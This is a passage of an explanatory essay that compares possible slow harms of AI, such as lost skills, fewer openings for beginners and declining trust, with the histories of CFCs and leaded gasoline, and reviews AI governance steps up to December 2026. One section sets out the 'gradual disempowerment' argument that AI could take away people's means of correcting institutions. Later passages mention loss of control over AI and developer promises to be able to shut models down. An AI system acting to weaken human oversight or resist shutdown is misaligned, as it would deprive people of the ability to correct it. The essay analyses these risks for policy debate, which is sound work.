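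AI also speeds up the measuring. The French researchers used a language model to estimate how much of each occupation AI could do, and the American researchers used exposure scores from GPT-4. Rating thousands of tasks by hand would have taken far longer. A language model's estimates of what AI can do may be wrong, but the American researchers got similar results with several other exposure measures.

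The optimists are right about jobs, because a large effect there would be hard to miss for long. But their comparison is less reassuring when measured in users instead of years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that close to half of American workers had already adopted AI, and leaded gasoline took about a decade to reach 80 per cent of the American market. AI is therefore not very early in its spread, even after only a few years, although DG Trésor still describes firms' use of it as modest.

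Fast analysis also can't replace a measurement that nobody took. Patterson could drill into old ice to find out how much lead the air once held, but there is no similar natural record of how well people could write, diagnose or check a calculation before they had AI. Someone has to test these skills while enough people still work without AI.

The harm also may not appear where the data are best. The ozone hole opened far from where scientists were looking for ozone loss, and observers at Halley Bay found it only because they had kept measuring ozone for other reasons. Economists are looking for slow harm from AI in employment, which is the obvious place, but few institutions regularly test what their staff can still do without AI or how often staff catch its mistakes.

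## Once noticed, would slow AI harms be stopped in time?

Doctors warned about leaded gasoline within its first three years on sale, yet American use kept growing until 1970. If researchers do notice a slow harm from AI and trace its cause, people will still have to decide to act, replace the cause and verify that the harm recedes. Five conditions made these steps easier or harder for the two chemicals:

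| Condition | CFCs | Leaded gasoline | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A dozen or so companies | A few makers of the additive, hundreds of refineries | A few leading developers, plus anyone who can run a downloaded model |
| A substitute that keeps the benefit | Took years to develop | Known since 1921 | Possible for some harms only |
| Cost of stopping | Small | Small, partly repaid by cheaper car maintenance | Large, and growing as firms come to rely on AI |
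| Rivalry between states | Some, over export markets | Little | Strong, especially between the United States and China |
| Can the damage be reversed? | Mostly, over decades | Largely not | Depends on the harm |

AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft joined a single meeting by video in November 2026. But some developers let anyone download their models, and a government can't recall those copies. Users can also make more copies of a downloaded model, whereas a CFC customer couldn't make more gas from a cylinder.

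Unlike CFCs and leaded gasoline, some harmful uses of AI have no safer substitute. CFCs cooled refrigerators because of how they evaporate and condense, and destroyed ozone because they contain chlorine, so chemists could look for a gas that cooled without destroying ozone. Refiners could likewise raise octane without lead. But when an employer uses AI to avoid hiring a beginner, the employer saves the wages the beginner would have earned. A better-designed model cannot keep that saving and prevent the beginner's loss, so a government could only limit the practice or compensate the people who lose.

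Lost skills fall in between. A hospital could have its doctors read one scan in five without AI, which would preserve some of their skill and give up about a fifth of the time AI saves. This would be a bigger sacrifice than switching refrigerants was, but the hospital would keep most of the benefit.

Susan Solomon suggests judging a technology by asking "how hard is this thing to unwind" if it proves a mistake. A company that stopped hiring beginners can start again within months, although the people it turned away have lost years of experience. But if every doctor who can work without AI retires, a hospital will have nobody to teach the next ones. That loss would be more like lead pollution than CFC damage, because the skill wouldn't come back by itself.

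### The Montreal Protocol as a model for AI

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, presents the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can coordinate on AI. Its newsletter piece *From Ozone to AI* calls inevitability a "spell" that people can break. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who host the group's podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, develop the argument with Solomon in the episode *The Crisis That United Humanity*.

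One argument is that AI companies and governments cut corners because each expects the others to keep racing. If everyone believes the race can't be stopped, nobody looks for another way to build AI, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling. CFC producers had no substitutes ready either, and looked for them seriously only under pressure. A first AI treaty could be useful even if it were weak, as the Montreal Protocol was in 1987, because governments could strengthen it later.

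Solomon told a similar story about cars. Industry leaders came to Washington to say they couldn't meet the emission limits in the Clean Air Act. A General Motors engineer then followed a committee staff member to the men's room and confided, "If you tell us to build a clean car, we'll build a clean car."

Solomon was less sure that the comparison works for AI. In her view, people solve environmental problems that are personal, perceptible and practical to fix. Skin cancer frightened people, a graph could show the ozone falling, and other chemicals could replace CFCs. CFCs also earned their makers too little to be worth a long fight, whereas she thinks AI companies are pursuing enormous profits. She added that many people don't understand AI well enough to demand a change. One of the hosts replied that AI companions, which people talk to as friends or partners, might make the problem personal.

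A single success refutes the claim that countries can never coordinate to restrict a profitable technology, but it doesn't show that they are likely to do so for AI, where several of the conditions are worse. The episode's web page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), also says that all 198 countries came together in Montreal in 1987, but only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed at first. The smaller number helps the group's case, because it means that an AI treaty could start small. However, the first signatories included the governments of the main CFC producers.

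Raskin also suggested that China could move first by banning AI systems that nobody can control, which would let other countries do the same without fear of falling behind. He admitted he didn't know how believable this was. The American ban on CFC spray cans shows the risk of going first, since American producers lost sales to European producers, who faced no such ban. A government might still ban a system that threatened its own power, but it would have much less reason to give up one that made its companies more productive while slowly eroding people's skills.

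### Does AI spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI can be controlled without drastic measures. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to change how they work. Most benefits and harms come only with the last step, which has usually taken decades. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

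AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make institutions cautious, and regulators can add checks.

They also argue that regulation can end a race to cut corners. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers neglected safety while other people bore the cost, and stopped racing when rules made them bear it themselves. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was known for caution and did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks.

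Narayanan and Kapoor see no obvious reason for states to race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt people in the country that allows it. They exclude military AI from this argument. If they are right, AI resembles leaded gasoline, where a country that banned it alone kept most of the benefit. Governments therefore had a reason to ban the fuel, but they were still slow to do so.

Slow harms are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as their own discussion of social media shows. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to people, and regulators have been slow to act. Slow AI harms such as lost skills, fewer openings for beginners and declining trust look much more like the effects of social media than like car crashes. Narayanan and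 Kapoor expect normal AI to cause job losses in some occupations, increase inequality and erode trust, though they doubt that these harms would threaten humanity's existence.

Slow adoption gives institutions time, but they may not use it, as the decades after the 1926 report on leaded gasoline show.

### Could AI weaken the people who would correct it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI may take away people's means of correcting their institutions. People now influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but they also have influence because these institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who could refuse an order.

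If AI does most of the work that institutions now need people for, votes and boycotts will lose force. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded mainly by oil. Companies and states hand more decisions to AI because they would otherwise fall behind rivals that do, so this can happen even if no AI system seeks power.

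One institution can't easily make up for another's failure. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on it for income when it no longer needs their taxes. Compensation, the obvious remedy when a harmful technology has no substitute, could therefore weaken people's political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", because the people who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the means.

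If AI took away people's income or vote, that would be a new kind of obstacle to correcting its harms. Neither CFCs nor leaded gasoline did this. American shoppers gave up spray cans, voters angry about smog got the Clean Air Act, and independent scientists challenged the lead industry.

Lead is a partial exception, because it damaged the brains of future voters and officials. But the Americans it harmed most were born in the late 1960s and were still young when the government began to remove lead from gasoline. Most of the judges and officials who made that decision had grown up before leaded fuel was common, although many would have been exposed to lead from paint and pipes. If the phase-out had come forty years later, the most heavily exposed generation would have been in charge of it. Even then, lead would have made people somewhat worse at solving problems, but the economy and the state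 would still have needed them as much.

The lead industry's control of research also made the mistake harder to correct. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry similarly used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Society eventually overcame the lead industry's influence, which is a reason for hope, but it needed scientists with other sources of income and courts that the industry didn't control.

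The argument assumes that AI will replace most human work, but the American payroll study has so far found no widespread job losses. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy during the early stages, so growth and prosperity wouldn't refute their theory. But they propose measurements that could, such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major business decisions that AI makes. If these stayed low while AI improved, that would be strong evidence against their theory.

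Norway is another reason for doubt because it has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers, though they might not if it also no longer depends on workers, soldiers and officials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because developers need customers, electricity and political permission, which a society in upheaval might not provide. But an upheaval would be a harmful way to correct the problem, and it would have to happen while people still had enough influence for it to matter.

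### What if use doubles every year?

If a technology's use doubles every year, the growth rate *g* in the delay formula is ln 2, or about 0.693. Over a wait of thirteen years, as long as the one before the Montreal Protocol, total use would be (2¹³ − 1) ÷ 0.693, or nearly 12,000 years' worth at the initial rate.

No product can keep doubling for long, so a more realistic case is one in which use doubles for five years and then stays level:

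| Delay | 5% growth | Doubling for 5 years, then level | Doubling throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| 13 years | 18 | 301 | 11,817 |
| 22 years | 40 | 589 | About 6 million |

If growth levels off, the totals are no longer absurd, but a 13-year delay still allows more than sixteen times as much use as 5 per cent growth would. If use kept doubling every year, society would have to respond within about three years and four months to keep the total to 13 years' worth of use at the starting rate, a rough figure for CFCs. The United States took four years just to ban CFCs from most spray cans.

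How quickly AI seems to be spreading depends on the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market release. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But most people used AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. More recent estimates put adoption at close to half of American workers, so that share can at most roughly double.

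The share of working hours spent using AI has more room to grow. If it doubled every year from its 2024 level, it would reach 100 per cent between 2029 and 2032, though it will presumably level off before then. A government that started its response in 2024 and took thirteen years would not finish until 2037. AI systems that work without a person at the keyboard could keep multiplying even after the share of working hours reached its limit.

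AI capabilities have grown faster than their use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that harm depends on what people do with a model, and that most businesses change more slowly than AI companies do.

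Even if people adopt AI slowly, its rapid improvement makes evidence about it go out of date. CFC molecules were the same in 1987 as in 1974, so researchers could build on thirteen years of findings. If researchers follow students for five years to see how an AI tutor affects their learning, its maker can reply that the model they studied no longer exists. The proof of harm that Robert Kehoe demanded might never be available for a product that changed every few months.

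Software is also easier to withdraw than either chemical. The phase-out of leaded gasoline had to wait for old cars to wear out, and CFCs are still leaking from old foam. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off for every user in a day. Deciding to do so would take longer, and so would rebuilding whatever skills and jobs people had lost.

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

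UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). This is part of the deciding step, but so far it is only a request for a decision.

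Governments have become more interested in AI. At the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so someone else will have to pursue the plan.

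The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Its role is to notice harms and trace their causes. The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels do similar work, but they advise governments that already have binding limits to tighten.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November, is also mainly a step towards deciding. Developers that signed it promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". The signatories also promise to share warnings about serious incidents, which could help people notice problems. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including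 those of Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Early press reports counted six countries and ten companies.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and its text sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The nearest precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which also set no limits but, unlike the Paris Call, was a treaty to which governments could add them. The Montreal Protocol then could not take effect until the main users of CFCs joined. An AI agreement with a similar requirement would probably not take effect without the United States and China.

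The American government has relied more on the companies. In September, President Donald Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. European governments also tried voluntary codes for CFCs before accepting binding limits.

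Anthropic acted on its own when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as people intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. The delay is both a decision and an attempt at replacement, since Anthropic hopes to build a safer model rather than give one up.

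*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). So a short delay need not scare investors, but it costs far less than abandoning a product, as DuPont did with CFCs.

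Guterres had warned in September that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Amodei also wants more than voluntary action, and has called for mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a block on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves as well. But he considers halting AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

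Most of these efforts target sudden dangers. The Paris Call emphasises cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Guterres raised one slow harm when he told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods had already undermined trust in institutions. But neither the Paris Call nor Anthropic's delay makes anyone responsible for acting if beginners' job prospects or doctors' unaided skills keep declining, or for checking afterwards whether they have recovered.
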